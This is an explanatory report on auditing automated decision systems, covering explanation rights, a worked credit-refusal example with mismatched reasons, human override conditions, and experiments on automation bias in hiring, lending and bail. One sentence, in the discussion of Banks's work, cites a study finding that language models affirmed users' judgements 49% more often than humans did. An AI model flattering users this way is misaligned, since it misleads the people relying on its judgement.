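The GDPR right covers only decisions made without real human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, even if a person makes the final choice (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. It does not mention trade secrets.

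It is unclear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act starts to apply. Under the amended Article 113, most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. But the rules that classify stand-alone systems as high-risk are postponed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so someone who requests an explanation before December 2027 may be told that no system yet counts as high-risk.

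The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the Court's reasoning in the Austrian case should also guide Article 86. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks for guidelines under which deployers would explain decisions without being asked, and give reasons if they refuse to explain. BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight. However, even a correct list of reasons for one decision cannot show that the training data were biased.

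### How a true reason becomes a false letter

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 0.60. The average applicant scores 0.80, and one applicant scores 0.52. The lender uses feature attributions to divide this applicant's difference from the average, −0.28, among the inputs, and then assigns each input to a standard reason code.

| Input | Attribution | Reason code |
| --- | --- | --- |
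| Monthly debt payments | −0.08 | Income |
| Age of oldest credit account | −0.06 | Credit history |
| Recent loan applications | −0.05 | Recent applications |
| Share of card limits in use | −0.04 | Card balances |
| Number of cards near their limit | −0.04 | Card balances |
| Highest card balance | −0.03 | Card balances |
| Time in current job | −0.01 | Employment |
| Income | +0.03 | Income |

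The three main reasons for the refusal are card balances (−0.11 in total), debt payments (−0.08) and a short credit history (−0.06). The applicant receives this letter:

> We could not approve your loan. The main reasons are that your income is too low, you have not been in your current job long enough, and you have too few credit accounts.

All three reasons are false, and each step of the process contributed an error.

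The software that writes the letters still uses last year's model, which gave time in the current job an attribution of −0.07 instead of −0.01. The old attributions add up to −0.34, which implies a score of 0.46, but the logged score is 0.52. Comparing the two scores would have revealed the mistake.

The software ranks each input separately before assigning reason codes. Together, the three card inputs are the largest reason, but none of them ranks in the top three by itself. A lender can therefore keep a factor out of its letters by splitting it into several inputs.

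Debt payments have no code of their own, so they share one with income. The applicant's above-average income counted in their favour. Adding up the attributions within each code would not solve this, because the +0.03 for income would offset part of the −0.08 for debt.

The code for credit history is correct, but its template sentence describes a different input, the number of accounts. An applicant who believed that sentence might open another account, which would add a recent application without making the oldest account any older.

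### Testing letters against the model

Auditors can find some of these faults without reading any letters. They list every input and filter that can lead to a refusal and check that each has its own code and an accurate template sentence. They also count how often each code appears. If a code appears far more often than the model's attributions would suggest, staff may be using it for reasons that have no code.

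The auditor then groups the refusals by whether they came from filters, the score or staff, and draws a sample from each group. In the running example, the lender refused 3,500 people. If staff reversed only approvals, 1,100 of these refusals came from filters, 2,260 from the score and 140 from staff. A simple random sample of 100 letters would include only about four from staff, who choose reasons by hand and may be the likeliest to get them wrong. The auditor would do better to draw, say, 60 letters from each group. If all 60 letters from a group are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of that group's letters are wrong.

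For each application refused because of its score, the auditor runs the logged inputs through the model version in use that day and checks that the score matches the log. If it does not, the recomputed reasons may also be wrong. The settlement described by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office requires Earnest to keep the records needed for this check: the inputs and prediction for each application, how it used the prediction, and each model's parameters and dates of use. It must keep documentation of each decision for four years. If a filter refused the application, the auditor checks that the letter names the rule. If staff refused it, the auditor compares the letter with the notes the reviewer made at the time.

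The auditor next recomputes the attributions and compares the main reasons with those given in the letter. The most serious error is citing a factor that helped the applicant, followed by omitting a main reason. Listing two reasons in the wrong order may matter little if their attributions are almost equal. Attributions can vary from run to run, so the auditor should repeat the calculation and record unstable cases separately from letters that misstate the reasons.

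Because attributions can mislead, the auditor also changes the factors that the letter names and reruns the decision. For the invented applicant, the results might be:

| Change | New score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income 20% higher | 0.54 | Refused |
| Two more years in the job | 0.53 | Refused |
| One more credit account | 0.50 | Refused |
| Oldest account five years older | 0.57 | Refused |
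| Card balances cut to 30% of limits | 0.63 | Approved |

The first three rows test the reasons given in the letter, and none of those changes comes close to reversing the decision. The fourth row shows that requiring a reversal is too strict a test of whether a reason is true, because a short credit history was a real reason for the refusal even though correcting it alone would not have changed the outcome. The auditor should therefore record how far each named factor moves the score, and whether changing all of them together reverses the decision.

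### Whether the person can act on it

An accurate reason for a decision may be useless as advice. For example, if a lender refuses someone credit because their oldest account is too new, they can only wait for it to age. US law accepts such a reason because the notice to the applicant only has to be accurate, but many lenders add suggestions, and applicants will often read a reason given alone as a suggestion too. Recourse means a change that the person can make and that would reverse the decision.

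The auditor tests a lender's advice in the same way as any counterfactual explanation, but also enters the side effects of the suggested change into the model. For example, if someone would use savings to pay off $6,000 of card debt and the model also uses savings, the auditor has to lower the savings figure by $6,000. The auditor also checks how long the change would take and what it would cost, since advice such as "earn $15,000 more" is rarely practical.

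Advice can also become outdated when the lender replaces its model. An applicant may pay off credit cards as advised, then be assessed by a new model that gives card balances less weight. Before each update, the lender can test recent advice on the new model and count how often it still works. If it often fails, the lender should honour the advice for a fixed period or stop giving it.

Recourse can differ between groups even when other metrics look acceptable. Suppose 60% of refused applicants in one group could get approval within a year by paying down debt, but only 35% could in another, where most refusals result from short credit histories. An auditor who compares only selection rates would miss that difference.

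### Whether readers understand it

The Court of Justice requires an intelligible explanation, and staff who work with credit scores every day are poor judges of whether applicants will understand one. The auditor can show letters to people who resemble the lender's applicants, including some who read the language less well, and ask them questions whose answers can be checked against the model. Examples are which fact counted most, which of two changes would help more, and whether that change would guarantee approval. Asking only whether the letter is clear is not enough, because a reader can find it clear and still misunderstand it.

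Suppose auditors randomly assign 60 people to read the current letter and 60 to read a revised one. If 27 of the first group and 42 of the second correctly identify the change that would help most, the revised letter raises the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points (z = 2.8). It still misleads or confuses 18 of its 60 readers, so the lender should keep revising it. A letter has to pass both this test and the comparison with the model, because readers would understand a clearly written reason even if it were false.

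### Short reasons and complete ones

For the invented applicant, the negative attributions add up to −0.31, and the three true reasons account for −0.25, or 81%. A letter with only the first reason would cover 35%. In a model with 200 inputs that each contribute a little, four reasons might cover much less, and the letter could be accurate and still leave out most of what counted against the applicant. The auditor can calculate the share covered for every refusal and report how often it is low.

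Accurate refusal letters cannot replace a test for bias, because a short letter lists only the main reasons for a decision and omits smaller influences. For example, a proxy for race might lower the score of everyone in a group by 0.02. This may not be a main reason for any single refusal, but it can push many people in that group below the threshold.

A sensible compromise is to put a few main reasons in the letter, offer on request a ranked list of reasons with worked examples of changes, as the Wiesbaden court demanded, and keep the full calculation for auditors, regulators and courts. People will not read 200 reasons, and the Court of Justice has ruled that a detailed account of every step does not count as an explanation.

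A lender can also keep a complete explanation short by using a simpler model. PPC Land reports that in April 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score with 12 criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, and published point values that let people work out their own score. The Wiesbaden court counted this against SCHUFA because it saw no good reason to keep the old score secret when the company was about to publish the new one in full.

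## What a human reviewer needs in order to override the system

An applicant who gets an accurate refusal letter may still need somebody to change the decision, and a policy that promises human review does not prove that a reviewer can change it. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the case, which covers 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator CNIL reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in its summary, *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed, and it told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver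 suspensions*.

### Four points at which a person can intervene

| Point of intervention | Who should hold the power | What triggers it | Evidence that it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the decision takes effect | The reviewer handling the case | Every case that the organisation claims a person decides | Log times for the review and the decision; a test case that a reviewer reverses |
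| On appeal | Someone other than the first reviewer | A request from the person affected | Reversals that reached the person's account, and how long they took |
| Changing a threshold or rule | A named manager or committee | A metric outside its limit, or repeated reversals on appeal | The change log; a rerun of old cases under the old and new rules |
| Switching the system off | A named manager and a deputy | Conditions written in advance, such as corrupted data | A drill |

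The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. One chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), requires human involvement before the organisation applies the decision, while someone can still change it. A person must be involved in every case, because spot checks leave the remaining decisions without any human involvement. Designing the model or entering the data does not count as human involvement. The auditor can check the timing in the decision log. If the system blocked an account at 9:02 and a reviewer first opened the file at 14:30, the review came too late.

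The ICO's chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) covers reviews that people request after an automated decision. The reviewer needs the original data and any new evidence from the applicant. The organisation has a month to act, or up to three months for complex requests. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are sound, because people may not know they can appeal. Frequent reversals may mean the system is faulty, so the results of appeals have to reach whoever can change its rules.

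The power to change a rule matters most for people whose cases no reviewer sees. The example lender's filter refuses 1,100 people with short credit histories before an underwriter opens their files. It is unclear whether UK law would count these refusals as automated decisions. The ICO's draft excludes simple rules that a person sets in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, but includes evaluations of personal information. A minimum credit history could fall into either category. The auditor should record who set the rule and when anyone last reconsidered it.

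Sometimes only the vendor can change a rule. Organisations that responded to a Dutch consultation questioned whether they had the authority to impose requirements on developers, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

### Five conditions for a real override

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers had formal authority to change a person's category, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from intervening effectively. The case comes from a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, summarised by the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. An auditor therefore has to check more than whether reviewers have the authority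 to override the system.

| Condition | Document | Interview question | System test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority to change the result | Override policy and job descriptions | Whose approval do you need to disagree? | Reverse a test case and follow it through to the letter or payment |
| Information beyond the score | Specification of the review screen | What do you look at that the model does not use? | Put a decisive fact in an attachment and see whether the reviewer can open it |
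| Competence | Training records and test results | What kinds of case does the system get wrong? | Hide the score in practice cases and ask for a reasoned decision |
| Time | Staffing plan and case volumes | What do you skip on a busy day? | Compare logged review times with the time a careful review takes |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Targets, bonus rules and appraisals | What happened the last time an override turned out badly? | Count the extra forms and approvals an override needs |

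Auditors should interview reviewers without their managers present. They should also check that reviewers' authority to override the system has limits. Underwriters at the lender Earnest allegedly had plenty of power to change decisions, but the company did not routinely record how they used it.

A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs can correct few of its mistakes. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft that the regulator finalised that July, describes how a misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like fraud, which a person would recognise as a typing error. In another of its examples, a warehouse system might flag an employee as an underperformer for clocking in late when they had been at the dentist. The ICO's draft describes a similar case, in which a manager reviews clocking-in data before issuing a warning for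 lateness, and counts this as meaningful involvement. The Dutch draft is more demanding because its questions also cover whether the manager could find out about the dentist.

More information does not always help a reviewer. The Dutch draft warns that reviewers have their own biases, and that asking someone for more details can burden them. It also describes a recruiter who interviews a candidate, doubts their leadership skills, then sees that an algorithm has rated those skills 9. The recruiter may give way because a number is easier to defend than an impression. Override forms should therefore accept reasons in words, and training should include practice at writing them.

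Auditors can check the time condition with arithmetic. Suppose the example lender receives its 10,000 applications over a year, and two underwriters each have 1,500 hours for reviews. The filter leaves 8,900 applications, so the underwriters have about 20 minutes for each. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, the lender needs 4,450 hours, or about three underwriters. Reviewing only the 6,640 applications that the model recommends approving would allow about 27 minutes each, but the lender would then refuse the other 2,260 without human review.

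Penalties for overriding can be informal, such as blame. Suppose a reviewer gets five times as much blame for an override that turns out badly as for following a bad recommendation. A reviewer who is 70% sure that the system is wrong can expect 1.5 units of blame for overriding it (0.3 × 5) and 0.7 for agreeing (0.7 × 1). To minimise blame, the reviewer would override only when more than 83% sure. In 2019 the ICO advised that reviewers must be confident they will not be penalised for overriding, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). An auditor can compare how managers handled the last ten overrides that went wrong with how they handled ten bad recommendations that reviewers had followed.

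### Suspending the system in a drill

The organisation should first rehearse the drill in a test environment, because a failed drill could delay real loans or benefits. The live drill takes place when the vendor's support desk is closed. The auditor asks the manager who has the power to stop the system to give the order through the normal channel. The auditor records the time from the order to the last automated decision, then looks for parts that are still active, such as overnight batch jobs, stored scores and queued refusal letters.

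When the model is shut down, staff decide new cases under the written fallback procedure, without seeing a score. The example lender receives about 40 applications each working day, and its two underwriters have 12 hours a day between them. If an assessment without the model takes an hour, they complete 12 a day, and the backlog grows by 28 a day, reaching 140 after a five-day week. The lender could not keep lending at its usual pace. It would need to train other staff or decide in advance which applications come first.

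The right fallback when the system is off depends on the harm that delay causes. An agency that uses a system to stop benefit payments for suspected fraud might keep paying until a person has examined the case. After a drill in which staff switch the system off and decide cases manually, the auditor rechecks a sample of their decisions and confirms that the restarted system has not overwritten them. If staff cannot complete the drill, the auditor records this as a finding, even if the off switch works.

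### What the law counts as human involvement

| Law | What it examines | What follows if the deployer fails the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Whether a significant decision rests solely on automated processing | The decision is unlawful unless a contract, a law or explicit consent permits it |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Whether people can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | A breach, even if a person makes every decision |
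| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Whether a significant decision has meaningful human involvement | The decision is generally lawful, but the deployer must provide safeguards |
| California's privacy rules | Whether the reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Duties on automated decisions apply, including notice and a right to opt out, with exceptions |

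The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the GDPR's test for automated decisions in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender that uses it "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The vendor that produces the score may then fall under Article 22, even though a bank employee signs the refusal. An auditor can ask the bank for cases in which it approved someone with a low score, and why. If the bank has none, it will struggle to argue that the score was only one consideration.

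Article 14 of the AI Act mainly requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For stand-alone systems, these duties apply from December 2027. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise the Act for lacking provisions on organisation-level oversight and on how long oversight should last. They add that the explanations it requires may encourage people to rely too much on a system.

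The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose test has applied in the UK since February 2026, does not define meaningful involvement. It requires consideration of how far a decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person, and lets ministers specify by regulation what counts. The ICO's draft adds some detail but was still not final in August 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account.

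California's test comes closest to a checklist, but it does not cover workload or penalties for disagreeing. None of the four laws sets a minimum time for a review.

### What the UK regulator found among employers

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers talked to the ICO about how they use automation in recruitment. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of them probably rely on solely automated decisions. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit or investigate them, so the findings do not show how common the practice is among UK employers.

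Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers were often unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them. The same hiring round can therefore include some candidates who got a real review and others who did not.

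The fault might be different under other laws. A manager who only glances at the output would not meet California's requirement to analyse it. Under the AI Act, the software might meet Article 14, since the manager can read every answer and ignore the colours, but the employer might still have breached Article 26 by giving the manager too little support. An auditor could detect the problem by comparing how long managers keep files open for candidates marked red and for those marked green.

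Employers' own accounts are much more reassuring. In a government survey of organisations that use AI, 84% said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). In another survey, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making. The ICO infers that many systems keep some human involvement, but its recruitment findings suggest another explanation, that organisations are classifying automated decisions as decision support.

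The ICO says employers can either make human involvement meaningful for every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, including explanations and appeals. Guildwise HQ's *Where a small business should stop automating* (2026) reports that the ICO has written to 16 organisations about their recruitment, and that they committed to act on its recommendations. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment for joint enforcement in 2027.

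### Does requiring human oversight protect flawed systems?

The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that such requirements can do harm. His argument has five steps:

1. Governments use algorithms that can be wrong, biased or too rigid, and policies try to control the danger by requiring a person to oversee them.
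2. This protects people only if the overseer can recognise and correct bad outputs.
3. Experiments suggest that people generally cannot do this reliably. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations do not dependably help.
4. The requirement therefore leaves the flaws in place while making the system appear safe, which helps agencies justify using it.
5. When something goes wrong, the overseer can take the blame, although the agency's leaders and the vendor had more control.

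Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

The fourth step is the hardest to prove, because nobody can observe what agencies would have done without the requirement. One case that fits is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing, partly because judges remained free to disregard them.

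Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on the system or lack time and knowledge, but still consider human oversight preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. One of their reasons, that a person can add empathy and context, challenges Green's second step. For example, a teacher who learns that a failing student has a learning disability can reach a fairer result without finding an error in the algorithm. This is a good reason to keep human review for unusual cases, but it depends on the reviewer having time and access to the person. They also argue that a human, unlike an AI system, can be held accountable. This is a less convincing reply to Green, who objects to blaming reviewers who had no real control.

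*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the people around a system as well as on one person's interaction with it. Reviewers learn from colleagues, including those who disagree with them. They need developers who understand their work, and contact with the people their decisions affect. AI may weaken these relationships if reviewers consult it instead of a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did.

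This view casts some doubt on how widely Green's third step applies, since a reviewer who can ask a colleague or telephone an applicant may notice more than one working alone from a score. But Banks draws on sociological research about expertise and does not measure how many errors such reviewers catch. She also accepts that reviewers working alone have repeatedly failed to prevent bias, and that design and governance have to change too. An auditor can check whether reviewers discuss difficult cases, whether applicants can reach them, and whether developers act on the errors reviewers report. A deployer that relies on its reviewers as a safeguard should also have evidence from its own cases that they catch mistakes.

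## Testing whether overrides happen and whether they help

Even reviewers with the time, information and authority to disagree with a system may approve whatever it recommends or change its decisions for the worse. An auditor can look for both problems in the decision log, but will also need tests because the log does not record which decisions were right.

### What the log can show

The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer did not follow the system's recommendation. Auditors need to break this rate down, because a single figure for the whole organisation hides most of what they want to know.

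| Measure | Calculation | What an unusual figure may mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides by reviewer | Each reviewer's overrides ÷ the cases they reviewed | If cases reach reviewers at random, a wide spread means that the result depends on who opens the file |
| Overrides by direction | Refusals changed to approvals ÷ recommended refusals, and the reverse | Reviewers may use their power only against applicants |
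| Overrides by group | The same two rates for each protected group | Reviewers may give one group the benefit of the doubt more often |
| Time per case | Median time from opening a file to closing it | Agreement within seconds suggests that nobody read the file |
| Reversals on appeal | Successful appeals ÷ all appeals, and ÷ all refusals | The first reviewer missed mistakes |

Review times and appeal success rates are easy to misread. A file can stay open while its reviewer is at lunch, so a long review time does not prove the review was careful. If a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 appeal and 20 win, those 20 are 40% of appeals but 2% of refusals. The share of refusals that were wrong is probably between these figures, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal but many of them never do.

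A low override rate may mean that the system is usually right or that reviewers approve everything. A high rate is also ambiguous. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides those 50, a rate of 5%. A reviewer who overrides 50 at random has the same rate, but on average corrects only 2.5 mistakes and creates 47.5 new ones, leaving 95 wrong decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

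### The example lender's overrides

For this example, treat the lender's 3,500 refusals as the system's recommendations, and suppose that reviewers reconsider all of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals reviewed | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Changed to approval | 300 (20%) | 100 (5%) |
| Of these, repay | 180 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Would repay if reviewers picked at random | 150 (50%) | 30 (30%) |
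| Share of wrongly refused good payers approved | 180 of 750 (24%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Selection rate after review | 80% | 52.5% |

The impact ratio falls from 0.667 to 0.656, so human review slightly widens the disparity. The gap in true positive rates also grows, from 9.4 to 10.6 percentage points. Reviewers chose better among group B's applicants, beating random selection by 30 points compared with 10 in group A, but they overrode far fewer cases in group B. An auditor who compared only the repayment rates of overridden cases would find 60% in both groups and might see no problem.

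These overrides reduce the lender's mistakes but can still lose it money. They correct 240 wrongful refusals and add 160 defaults, so the lender makes 80 fewer mistakes. But if a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender needs 80% of these loans to be repaid to break even, and only 60% are.

A real lender would learn the 60% once the loans had ended, but not the 50% and 30%, which depend on applicants it never lent to. Without those figures, it cannot judge its reviewers' skill. A repayment rate of 60% is much better than chance if 30% of refused applicants would repay, but worse than chance if 70% would. The lender could estimate the missing figures by approving a random sample of refused applicants, at the cost described earlier. When reviewers change an approval to a refusal, the lender does not even learn whether the overridden applicants would have repaid.

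### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known right answer that the auditor places among a reviewer's real cases. For example, the system might recommend refusing an applicant whose income has lost a zero, while the attached payslip shows the correct amount. The auditor also needs cases in which the recommendation is right, since a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. Two rates summarise the results:

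errors caught = wrong recommendations overridden ÷ wrong recommendations seeded

correct advice wrongly rejected = right recommendations overridden ÷ right recommendations seeded

The two rates together can separate a reviewer's ability from their willingness to override. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, does this with two numbers. Let q(x) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the curve below it, let H be the share of errors caught, and let F be the share of correct advice wrongly rejected. Then

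ability = q(H) − q(F)

reluctance to override = −½ × [q(H) + q(F)]

One reviewer catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct advice, while another catches 70% and wrongly rejects 22%. Their ability is almost the same (1.28 and 1.30), but the first is much more reluctant to override (0.64 against 0.12). The second catches more errors because they have a lower threshold for disagreeing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured ability and threshold separately in an experiment and found that recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required without changing their performance, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the change.

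The margin of error for either rate is at most about 1/√n, so 100 seeded errors give an estimate accurate to within 10 percentage points, and 400 to within 5. The true margin is wider if a few reviewers handle all the cases, since a careless reviewer will miss most of theirs. Detecting a reviewer who approves everything takes far fewer cases, because a reviewer who normally catches half of all errors would miss ten in a row only about once in 1,000 tests.

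Seeded errors should also be rare, because reviewers who meet one every hour will be more alert than usual. *Human-AI collaboration*, by Collins, describes an experiment in which recruiters were about 72% accurate without AI, 75% with an AI that was 75% accurate, and 74% with one that was 85% accurate. They would have done much better by accepting everything the better AI recommended. The experimenter attributed this to people no longer paying attention when an AI is very good. Seeding 2% of the example lender's 8,900 reviewed applications would provide 178 test cases a year, enough for 89 wrong recommendations and 89 right ones.

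Seeding test cases deceives staff, so the deployer should tell reviewers that test cases exist, without saying which ones, and agree in advance how it will use the results. If managers punish individuals for missing one or two, reviewers will start overriding recommendations to protect themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known-wrong cases for training, which is a better use of an individual's results than punishment. The auditor should invent applicants rather than alter a real person's recommendation, stop the test cases before they trigger a credit search or a payment, and remove them from the data used for bias metrics. Test cases also take reviewers' time away from real applicants.

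### A second review without the recommendation

Seeded cases contain only the errors the auditor thought of. For a broader test, a second reviewer decides a sample of real cases without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The recommendation must be hidden because it can influence even an expert. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

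Suppose the auditor does this for 300 cases. In 40, the first reviewer agreed with the system and the second did not. In 16, only the second reviewer agreed with it. The test used earlier for pairs of résumés gives z = (40 − 16)/√(40 + 16) = 3.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The first reviewers probably agreed with the system more often than they would have if they had decided on their own. This is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny.

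This does not prove that they were wrong to follow it. A senior reviewer who also hasn't seen the recommendation can decide the cases on which the others disagree, and the auditor can use those decisions to estimate the same two rates as for seeded cases. The auditor should also send the senior reviewer some cases on which everyone agreed, because the people and the system may have made the same mistake. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes the use of more than one reviewer per case among its questions for compliance with the EU's AI Act. Two reviewers who both see the recommendation are a weaker check, because it can sway them both.

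### Showing the recommendation at random

The strongest test of a recommendation's influence is to show it to reviewers in a random half of cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this with bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk tool recommended either releasing the arrested person on a signature or requiring a cash deposit. The researchers recorded its recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only some.

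| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing the judge the tool's recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 points. The first column shows that most of the agreement would have happened anyway. An auditor with only the second column would see that the judge followed the tool three times out of four and might suspect automation bias.

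The design also gets round part of the selective labels problem. The number of good payers a lender wrongly refuses equals all the good payers minus the approved ones. Nobody knows how many good payers there are, but random assignment makes their share about the same in both halves, so it cancels out when the lender compares them:

change in mistakes = change in approved defaulters − change in approved good payers

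Suppose that, per 1,000 applicants, reviewers who see no recommendation approve 570 good payers and 70 defaulters, and reviewers who see it approve 590 and 60. The change in mistakes is (60 − 70) − (590 − 570) = −30, so the recommendation prevents 30 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. The lender still does not know the total number of mistakes in either group. The calculation also assumes that the recommendation affects repayment only through the decision, so reviewers must not tell applicants about it.

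In Dane County, showing the recommendation did not significantly change the number of mistakes, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. By the rough sample-size formula given earlier, 945 cases in each half are enough to detect a gap of about 6 percentage points around a rate of 30%, but detecting a 2-point gap would take 8,400 in each half. Few deployers have that many cases, so auditors can more often measure whether recommendations change decisions than whether they improve them.

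### Whether professionals resist a biased system

In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the largest experiment on whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. They conducted it for the European Commission with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports the experiment, and their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design in more detail.

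More than 500 members of the public first acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI, whose inputs included gender and nationality, and a "fair" AI, whose inputs did not. Professionals in human resources and banking then each made 12 choices between two applicants. Those in human resources earned more if their chosen applicant had done more sums, and the bankers earned more if theirs had returned more money. The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide without AI, 474 to see grades and explanations from the fair AI, and 477 to see them from the generic one.

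Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans did not shrink. The generic AI favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, and the professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians. They were as likely to follow their AI as the other group was to follow the fair AI, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. On average, the two groups rated their AIs as equally fair.

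Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The system still reversed the direction of their gender bias, so auditors can't infer from frequent disagreement alone that reviewers are judging independently.

The professionals did not make real hiring or lending decisions, and doing sums is a poor stand-in for most jobs. The AI also graded applicants from the same pool it was trained on, so its advice may have been unusually good. In later interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment said they generally put their employer's interests first and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account, published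 by its EU Policy Lab, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### The University of Washington experiment

Participants followed biased advice much more closely in Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), *No Thoughts Just AI*, an online experiment with 528 people in the US. In each of four rounds, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants first chose without AI, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. Choosing three people usually meant picking more from one group than the other, and the researchers measured how often white candidates were the majority. These are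 the results for well-paid jobs:

| Simulated recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

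In University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson said that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. This may overstate how much people resisted obvious bias, since participants followed even the most extreme bias about 90% of the time. The exception was people who said the recommendations had not mattered to them. Their choices barely changed when the AI severely favoured the group that fitted common stereotypes about the job, but changed a great deal when it favoured the other group.

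The unqualified candidate worked much like a seeded case. The AI never recommended this person, but participants chose them in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%). Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds, so the table describes people who were paying some attention.

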